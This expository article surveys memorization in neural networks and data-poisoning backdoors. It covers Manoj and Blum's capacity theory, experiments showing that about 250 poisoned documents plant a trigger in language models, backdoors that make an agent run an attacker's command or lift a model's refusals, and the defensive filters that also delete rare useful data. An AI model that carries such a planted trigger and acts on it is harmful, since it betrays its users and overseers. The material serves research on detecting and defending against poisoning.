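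The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. To find out why, Becker and colleagues trained on smaller samples of ImageNet, where the penalty no longer helped. They also used a version of ImageNet in which some classes are deliberately rare. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while the more common classes improved only sometimes. When they added wrong labels to the data, the penalty improved accuracy substantially.

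This is what one would expect if memorization is useful where data are sparse and harmful where the labels are wrong, but it is not a clean test of the theorem. Rare classes differ from odd pictures within a common class, as Li and colleagues point out. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 came from near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets, and this harm shrank when Becker and colleagues used a version of the dataset without them. The gain on ImageNet also does not show that a network can be accurate without memorization, because the penalty applied only to the last layer and led the network to memorize more in its earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized every layer, the gain disappeared.

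Their measure of memorization also has almost no correlation (0.08) with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to similar pictures in the training set. The network may represent each of two similar pictures individually, so the extra layer can tell them apart, but each would have a low Feldman-Zhang score because the other is enough to predict its label. Feldman and Zhang's score measures how poorly the rest of the data predicts an example, while the newer score measures how much of the individual picture the network retains. A method that reduces one may therefore leave the other unchanged.

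### Text classifiers

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They adapted DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to each task using 6,920 to 10,000 training examples.

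Zheng and Jiang used influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its prediction on an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training. This takes much less compute than retraining thousands of models, but the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which deep networks do not have. As a check, they applied the method to images and found the same pattern as Feldman and Zhang.

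The film reviews come with ratings of individual phrases, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical each sentence was. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence were positive. The share was 36% in the tenth of negative sentences with the highest memorization scores and 15% in the tenth with the lowest. One heavily memorized negative review begins by praising the film's "tremendous promise" and then complains about the screenplay. Zheng and Jiang traced its score to individual words and found that it came mainly from the praise, which suggests the wrong label.

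On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The direction agrees with the image results, but the effect is small, about 26 extra mistakes instead of 13 on a test set of 1,821 sentences. The model was already pretrained, so it may have needed rare examples less than the image classifiers, which were trained from scratch. Zheng and Jiang also did not look for matched training and test examples, which were the best evidence from images.

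### Memorization in language models

Counterfactual memorization is the counterpart of the memorization score for language models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports it in all three text collections it examined, using models far smaller than GPT-3. The main obstacle to measuring it in larger models is the compute needed to train so many of them. According to *TRAP* (2026), two models trained on a random split of the data are enough for an estimate that is right on average but noisy for any one text.

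Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that the field lacks a widely adopted definition of memorization, and the choice of definition affects the results. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test than the counterfactual one. A text counts as memorized only if the model predicts it better than a model trained without it does at any point in training. The paper proposes this because a model trained for too long gets worse at predicting unseen text, which widens the gap between the two models even if the one trained on the text has learned nothing more about it.

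The fact that a language model memorizes does not show that memorization improves it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it does in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by suppressing memorization in a trained model and measuring which abilities got worse.

Their method uses curvature, which describes how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights move in a particular direction. Each memorized passage produces high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is mostly low when averaged over a large amount of text. Average curvature stays high in directions that many inputs rely on. The weight components with low average curvature are therefore the ones that only a few inputs rely on. Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the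 low-curvature components from three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. It also lost most of a separate set of famous quotations, falling from 99.9% to 16.1%, although nobody had used them to choose the edit. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

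| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed, while its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, since Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data. In mathematics, the edited model sometimes set out a problem exactly as the original had but got the sum wrong, giving 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

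The results suggest that recitation and knowledge of rare facts depend on some of the same weights, so suppressing one tends to damage the other. This is broadly consistent with Feldman's theory, but the experiment removed weights, not training examples, and doesn't show that the model memorized each lost fact from a single text. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts, from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why arithmetic suffers. It may rely on precise, rarely used mechanisms instead of memorized sums. They also don't claim to have erased the memories, which might return with further training.

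But the same edit raised accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7% in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. It also cut the share of these false labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Suppressing memorization is worthwhile when much of what the network has memorized is wrong. In OLMo-2, which had learned from real text, the edit removed useful knowledge along with the recitation.

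### How much fits, and how quickly

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues estimate a language model's total capacity for memorization by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains must be memorized. As the dataset grows, the amount retained rises and then levels off at the model's capacity, which they estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the rate holds for larger models, a 7-billion-parameter model could memorize about 3 gigabytes. Models trained on real text memorized until they reached capacity, then memorized less of it as they began to generalize.

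Other methods give lower figures:

- *Physics of Language Models* reports 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. As *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out, that was after a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, and after 100 times the figure was only 1 bit.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits for small models trained on random labels.
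- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the small add-on modules that developers often use for fine-tuning, and finds at least 2 bits per parameter of the module on one language model.

These capacity estimates differ in what the model has to store, how long it trains and what counts as stored, so there is no single constant. Capacity is also only a total, so it doesn't show whether a model uses its bits to store rare facts, duplicated licences or mislabelled examples.

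For rare examples, how quickly a model memorizes may matter more than how much it can store. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when the text is repeated more often, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. Larger models' greater capacity does not by itself explain why they should need fewer repetitions.

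Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, as in Feldman's example. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity was 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models again needed fewer repetitions, even though random bits have no structure for a better model to exploit.

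Rarer sequences also needed fewer repetitions to be memorized than common ones. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. Models tend to memorize rare sequences later in training, so Nguyen and colleagues suspected that practice at memorizing had made the models faster at it. To test this, they replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. By the end of training on the new set, it had largely forgotten the old one.

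These models are tiny, and random bits are not language, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But if larger language models acquire the same skill, how often a passage occurs in the training data will become a weaker guide to whether they have memorized it.

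## How a small number of poisoned examples can plant a behaviour

Suppose someone wants the bird club's app to answer "heron" whenever a picture has a small blue star in the corner. They slip photographs of other birds into the training set, each with the star and the label "heron". If the members' own photographs never contain the star, the app can learn this rule and still label every normal photograph correctly. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a model has the capacity to learn such a rule and how many poisoned examples are enough to teach it.

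### Room for an extra rule

Manoj and Blum consider tasks with two labels. The learner has a fixed collection of models, the model class, which includes a model h* that labels every input correctly. It can pick any model from this collection that makes no mistakes on the training set. The attacker chooses a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label, adds it to examples of one class and gives them the label of the other. The attack succeeds if the learner's model then mislabels nearly all new inputs of that class that contain the trigger, however much clean data the learner has.

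Whether this can happen depends on the memorization capacity of the model class, which is the largest k for which the class can memorize some k separate sets of inputs. The class can memorize the sets if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign each set one of the two labels, it contains a model that gives the sets those labels and still agrees with h* on normal data with probability 1. Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant because a normal input has zero probability of falling in any of them.

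For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can create by adding an allowed trigger to inputs of the attacked class. In this setting, an attack can meet the conditions above if and only if the capacity for these sets is at least 1. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

A linear classifier shows how a model can have room for a planted behaviour. Suppose each photograph is a list of d = 100 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "heron" if the total is positive. Normal photographs vary in only s = 60 directions, so in suitable coordinates the last 40 numbers are zero in all of them. The weights on those 40 numbers don't affect the output for any normal photograph, so no amount of clean data will determine them.

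A trigger can use one of these spare directions. Let w* be the weights of the correct classifier, u a spare direction of length 1, and η the strength of the trigger. A classifier with weights w* + cu gives a photograph x with the trigger the total

(w* + cu) · (x + ηu) = w* · x + cη,

because neither x nor w* has a component along u. If the totals for normal photographs always lie between −3 and 3, a trigger with η = 0.5 and a weight of c = 7 adds 3.5, and the answer is always "heron". With c = −7, it never is. Normal photographs keep their old totals either way. Each of the 40 spare directions can hold its own rule, so the memorization capacity is at least 40, or d − s in general. Manoj and Blum also prove that if d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will usually work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what normal data look like.

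Now suppose the normal data leave no gaps. Each photograph is two numbers, the photographs fill a disc evenly, and the classifier is a straight line through the centre. Turning the line by one degree changes the labels on 1/180 of the disc, so the new line would mislabel about 56 of 10,000 clean photographs. Every line except the correct one gets some normal photographs wrong, so the classifier cannot learn an extra rule without making such errors. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity of such linear classifiers is zero whenever the data fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, in any number of dimensions.

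Full coverage doesn't protect a more flexible model class. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct rule switches its answer 4 times, but the class allows up to 10 switches. A model can use two of the six spare switches to change its answer at a single point and change it back. A single point has probability zero, so this doesn't affect accuracy on normal data. The model can do this at three points, so the capacity is at least 3.

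The definition requires perfect agreement on normal data, so a capacity of zero doesn't rule out a backdoor that spoils one normal prediction in a million, which an attacker might settle for. Memorization capacity counts extra rules, so it has little to do with the storage capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in bits. A rule such as "answer 'heron' if there is a star" takes up very little storage.

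### How many poisoned examples are enough

When there is room for a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples that is enough to plant it is of the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that a model class can label in every possible way. It is a standard measure of how flexible the class is and an upper limit on the memorization capacity.

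Ignoring constants, a class with a VC dimension of 100 would need about 1,030 poisoned examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula doesn't include the amount of clean data, so the same 1,030 examples would be enough whether they made up 9% of a training set with 10,000 clean examples or 0.01% of one with 10 million. Manoj and Blum point out that the attack will still work as the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero.

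This is because clean examples contain no information about what to do when the trigger is present. The poisoned examples are in effect a small, separate training set for that one question, and the formula gives the number of examples usually needed to learn an answer from scratch.

The result assumes a learner that accepts any model that makes no mistakes on the training data. A learner with stricter requirements can sometimes detect the attack. Manoj and Blum give a linear example in which the learner also limits the size of the weights and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the two classes. No allowed model can then fit a training set with enough poisoned examples. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a model without backdoors is about as hard as filtering out the poisoned examples.

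### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of clean data matters in language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

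A backdoor counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

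In the main runs, the amount of data grew with model size, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, and larger models might learn from fewer examples, as Nguyen and colleagues found with random bits. Results hardly changed in the runs with half and double the data, which suggests that dilution is weak, but those runs cover only a fourfold range.

A second set of experiments separated the two effects more thoroughly. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three points in Pythia's original training, roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway and almost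 at the end. All three versions learned the backdoor after about four batches of poisoned data, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. (A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters.)

The backdoor was fairly precise. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests and didn't switch language without a trigger. Phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor at first, but further training on clean data quickly corrected this.

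The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, learned to switch to German more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, but Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

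Other parts of the training procedure matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Concentrating many poisoned examples in the same batch also raised the number needed, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training, and there is no reason to expect the same number for others.

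Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors. In three Pythia runs where the backdoor had reached nearly 100% success, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, at a different speed in each run. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples brought success close to zero. Training directly against the behaviour worked faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 removed it almost completely from Pythia. The main experiment, with 250 documents, measured the backdoor straight after pretraining, so it did not test whether such behaviours survive realistic safety training.

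Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use, so applying the result to those models is an extrapolation.

### Why the theory gives a much larger number

In both Manoj and Blum's formula and these experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. The results differ on the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned examples for both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion. The number in the formula grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks grows at least roughly in line with the number of parameters. The formula should therefore give a number in the billions for either model, and about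 20 times as many for the larger one.

This is consistent with the formula, which gives a number that is always enough, though fewer may do. The formula has to cover every model that fits the training set, including those that treat each poisoned example as a separate exception and don't generalise to new inputs with a trigger. A large enough model class contains many such models, but training evidently results in a model that fits the poisoned documents in a much simpler way, by using the one feature they all share.

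The theorem therefore can't explain why 250 documents were enough, or why 100 were too few. Its assumptions don't match the experiments either, since a language model never predicts its training text without mistakes. The theorem does give a reason why clean data fail to dilute a backdoor, and that reason doesn't depend on the model's details.

### Fewer examples, weaker effects

A handful of training examples can slightly change a model's predictions. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training pictures from one class without changing their correct labels. They then added it to test pictures and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. They used three image collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures each. When the pattern was strong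 random noise, one to three altered training pictures were enough to produce a clear increase in this count.

Accuracy on normal test pictures barely changed. On test pictures with the pattern, accuracy began to fall noticeably only with about 10 to 100 altered training pictures. It takes fewer examples to shift a model's probabilities than to change its answers, which is one reason this experiment and Souly and colleagues' have such different thresholds. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn the pattern more easily.

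This can happen without an attacker. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as grass or autumn. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of a single kind of object in that setting. In five of nine trials, adding ten such photographs made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

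To explain the results, they analysed linear regression on data in which a pattern occupies its own directions. If the pattern is strong compared with the ordinary variation in those directions, its influence jumps as soon as the share of altered examples rises above zero. This resembles Manoj and Blum's linear case. Where normal data hardly vary, the model can put a large weight on the pattern while barely worsening its other predictions.

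### When clean examples disagree

Some poisoning attacks work without a trigger. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that flip the labels of training examples from one subpopulation, so that the model does badly on that group and normally elsewhere. Clean examples from the same group contradict the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the group matters. If a model's predictions for a group depend only on the training labels in that group, the attacker has to flip more than half of those labels.

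Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 such experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. When they flipped two-thirds of a group's labels, the largest models lost more accuracy on that group than the smallest did. Their loss was 89% greater for the census records, 45% for the comments and 22% for the photographs.

Most of the difference between models came from medium-sized groups. Flipping two-thirds of the labels in a group of 314 comments lowered accuracy on that group by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. For the biggest groups, model size made almost no difference, because there were enough flipped labels to lower accuracy in all of the models. The smallest groups were hard to poison, and their accuracy fell on average by only 4 points in the comments and 9 points in the photographs.

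That last result is compatible with Feldman's argument that models must memorize rare cases, because a model can memorize a flipped label without applying it to anything else. Gupta and colleagues defined the groups by human annotations, such as hair colour and age, and the network may represent two people who share those annotations quite differently. In Feldman's terms, coupling within these groups is weak. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model doesn't generalize the poisoned labels across the whole group.

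The fraction of poisoned data also matters when the poison degrades a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of a language model's training text and measured its perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. Clean and corrupted text affect the same predictions here, so adding clean text dilutes the damage. A backdoor avoids this dilution because its trigger is missing from the clean data.

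### Larger models and further training

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it follow instructions. Two recent studies have conflicting results on whether larger models retain more or less of the poison's effect after this training.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether public comments on web pages could be used to poison training data. They simulated this on archived pages, without posting anything on real sites, and estimated that a comment on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

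They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The passages contained no trigger. Using prompts that were not in the training data, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

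Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share fixed, so their larger models saw more poison. But they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to match models that saw similar amounts:

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Effect in a smaller model | Effect in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters: +11.1 points |
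| 560,000 | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

In each row, the larger model was trained on about ten times as much clean text, yet the effects are similar in three of the four rows. Souly and colleagues' result would suggest roughly this, although the behaviour planted here is a general preference rather than a backdoor, and clean text about these companies could have contradicted it.

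Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of the shift, and the two largest retained less than 15%. The remaining effects in the largest models were between 1 and 3 points. They were measured with 20 test prompts for each of three pairs of companies, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

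Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more complex behaviour. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave them three stages of clean training. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the model ran the command at least once in 32 tries. With one trigger, the success rate rose with model size from 13% to 52% to 93%. With a second trigger, it rose from 2% to 4% to 10%.

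The studies may disagree because the company preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which instruction tuning can reshape, while clean training contains no examples of what to do after a trigger. That would explain why a backdoor lasts longer than a preference, but not why model size has opposite effects, and neither study tested it. *Fragile Giants* cites earlier work by Bowen and colleagues, which found that larger language models were generally more vulnerable to backdoors, except in the Gemma-2 family. The effect of model size on poisoning may not follow a single rule.

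Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, as their 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. When they reduced this to 2,500 for the largest model and the second trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. A count of 250 is therefore a poor guide to behaviours that are harder to learn and have to survive several stages of further training. Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the compute to check.

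### Is a backdoor a memorized example?

Each poisoned document has a very low memorization score, like the much-copied software licence, because leaving out one of 250 changes almost nothing. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so each of the extra 150 can have added, on average, at most 1/150 of the full effect. The 250 documents have a high score as a group, because the model would have no backdoor without them.

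The backdoor also works on text that was not in the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested the trigger on 300 prompts from outside the training data. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the first trigger was a family of similar strings, and the backdoor worked equally well on strings that had appeared in the poisoned documents and on those that had not (92.2% and 92.0%). By the usual standards of machine learning, the model successfully generalized the attacker's rule from a few hundred consistent examples.

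A model usually learns much less from a memorized singleton than from a set of poisoned examples. The photograph of the heron in fog helps it label other pictures of herons in fog, because they resemble the photograph as a whole. A trigger works on inputs that have nothing else in common, because the model has learned which feature matters from several hundred documents that share only the trigger. A single photograph leaves it unclear whether the label goes with the bird, the fog or the branch behind them.

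A model sometimes learns the wrong feature from a single example. Yang and colleagues describe a face classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. They call this partial memorization, because the model retains one part of an example and applies it to other pictures. Like a singleton, it comes from one picture, but its effect resembles that of a weak trigger.

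With both backdoors and singletons, the model learns something that the rest of the training data neither supports nor contradicts, and the data alone don't show whether it is worth learning. Suppose a few hundred pages from a bilingual website all have the same unusual heading, followed by a German translation. A good language model should learn to continue in German after that heading, but the language-switching backdoor has the same form.

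The analogy doesn't extend to whether a model needs the memorization to be accurate. Feldman's theorem concerns examples from the same source as the test data, where failing to fit singletons makes a model less accurate. Manoj and Blum stress that memorizing a backdoor is additional to learning the task, so a model without the backdoor would do just as well on normal data. Feldman's result therefore doesn't show that accurate models must be vulnerable to backdoors.

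Stopping models from learning singletons wouldn't help much either. If a pattern occurs 250 times in the training data, that is much stronger evidence that it will recur than a single occurrence would be. A model that ignored every singleton could still learn the backdoor, though it would fail to learn the foggy heron.

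## Why filtering out unusual data also removes useful data

An obvious defence against poisoned data is to find and delete the bad examples before training the final model. A developer who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't search for it directly, and many filters instead flag examples that are unusual. Useful rare examples are unusual too, so a filter that deletes the poisoned pictures with the blue star may also delete a useful picture of a heron in fog.

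### How outlier filters score examples

An outlier filter scores every training example for how unusual it is and deletes the highest-scoring ones. One common score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example's label. The loss on a typical pigeon falls early in training, because the model learns the same label from thousands of other pigeons. A pigeon mislabelled "heron" keeps a high loss for longer, because its label conflicts with those of the other pigeons. A correctly labelled heron in fog also keeps a high loss, because the training data contains hardly any similar pictures.

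Other filters measure distance. A trained network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and similar pictures usually get similar lists. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use these lists as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the representations vary most.
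4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

This can work because a trigger is strong evidence for the attacker's label, so the network represents it strongly, which moves all the poisoned examples in the same direction. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned example lies a distance Δ from the average clean one. The poisoned group adds roughly εΔ² to the variance along the line between the two averages, and the group stands out if this added variance is large compared with the ordinary variance σ². Tran and colleagues prove that Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε is enough for the method to separate nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones.

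The lemma's condition is met at a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 4,900σ when 250 examples in a billion are. A smaller distance may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but a tiny group of examples has little effect on the variance.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training pictures in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned pictures to one class made a network misclassify about 90% of the test pictures that contained the trigger. The filter often removed all the poisoned pictures, and the retrained network did about as well on the test pictures with the trigger as one trained on clean data.

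The filter also deletes many clean pictures. The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method removes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned pictures from every class. If the developer correctly suspects 250 poisoned pictures, the method deletes 3,750, of which at least 3,500 are clean. That is 7% of the clean data, and the method selects these pictures because they are unusual.

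### Rare groups that score like poison

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how filtering out poisoned data affects rare groups. One of their datasets has 4,795 photographs of land birds and water birds, each against a background of land or water. Water birds on land are the smallest group. They tested EPIC, a defence that repeatedly removes examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of other examples. EPIC removed nearly all the poisoned examples in most tests, but it removed the smallest group at a similar rate.

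Compared with a version that could not delete examples from rare groups, the ordinary filter lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group by 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest drop, from 54.8% to 40.5%, was on photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy on those photographs was 93.9% with the version that protected rare groups and 94.0% with the ordinary filter, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the drop.

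The same confusion affects methods designed to help rare groups. One such method trains a model, finds the examples the model gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. On the celebrity photographs, this method gave extra weight to 96.7% of the smallest group and 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers excluded the poison from the extra weighting.

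Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled poison will usually have a *higher* loss than examples from any legitimate group. One assumption is that the poison consists of examples from the model's easiest group with their labels flipped. When the poison has the highest loss, a method that boosts high-loss examples will boost it along with the rare groups. A filter with a high enough cut-off would remove the poison and spare the rare groups, but it is hard to know where to put the cut-off.

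*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) reports that most detectors of wrong labels filter small classes more aggressively than large ones. Keeping the most trusted half of each class, rather than of the whole dataset, at least prevents a small class from disappearing. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) says the filter it proposes may flag more examples from minority classes, because the model's behaviour on them is less stable during training.

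### A billion documents

When poison is extremely rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless documents. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and the filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about a million harmless ones.

| | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
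| Before filtering | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Deleted | 247 or 248 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept | 2 or 3 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one in 4,000 of the deleted documents is poisoned. Checking all the deleted documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about eight working years.

This filter works well as a defence. The two or three documents that get past it are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and an attacker would need to plant a hundred times as many to get the same number through. The developer also loses only 0.1% of the data, which would hardly matter if the filter's mistakes were random.

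But outlier filters don't make their mistakes at random. Suppose that 1% of the documents, or 10 million, are of rare kinds, and that all the false alarms are among them. The developer then loses a tenth of the rare documents, including every example of some kinds that occurred only once or twice.

Real filters can also have much higher false-alarm rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures and tests it on data that contain no poison. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single-source data and 20% from a mixture of sources. In one of the collections, it removed 5% of all examples but 43% of those that ranked as extreme on at least three of its six measures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer in the illustration would lose 50 million harmless documents.

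### Which documents disappear

No survey covers what poisoning filters delete from web-scale text, but developers already use other automatic filters to select such text for quality. *AboutMe* (2024) examines ten filters for quality and English, some of which score a page by its similarity to a chosen "high quality" collection. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), earlier research found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from larger schools and schools in wealthier and urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites evidence that the block list used for C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removes African American Language.

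A poisoning filter that flags unusual text would probably have similar effects. It would likely remove text in dialect or old spelling, code in rare programming languages, and the only web page about an obscure painter.

Quality filters catch some poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a publicly available quality classifier rated all of its poisoned texts as low quality, though nobody had tried to make those texts look natural. Graf and colleagues tested poison that looked like ordinary web comments. About 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments survived a standard set of filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the poison only by removing most pages with comments.

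Another test used rewriting, in which a model rephrases documents before training. This removed unnatural strings of text but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A faithful rewrite keeps a document's claims whether or not they are true.

### When a trigger is also a feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that filtering has a more basic problem, which is that a backdoor trigger can look like an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a photograph of a cat in a hat could also plausibly appear in an ordinary dataset.

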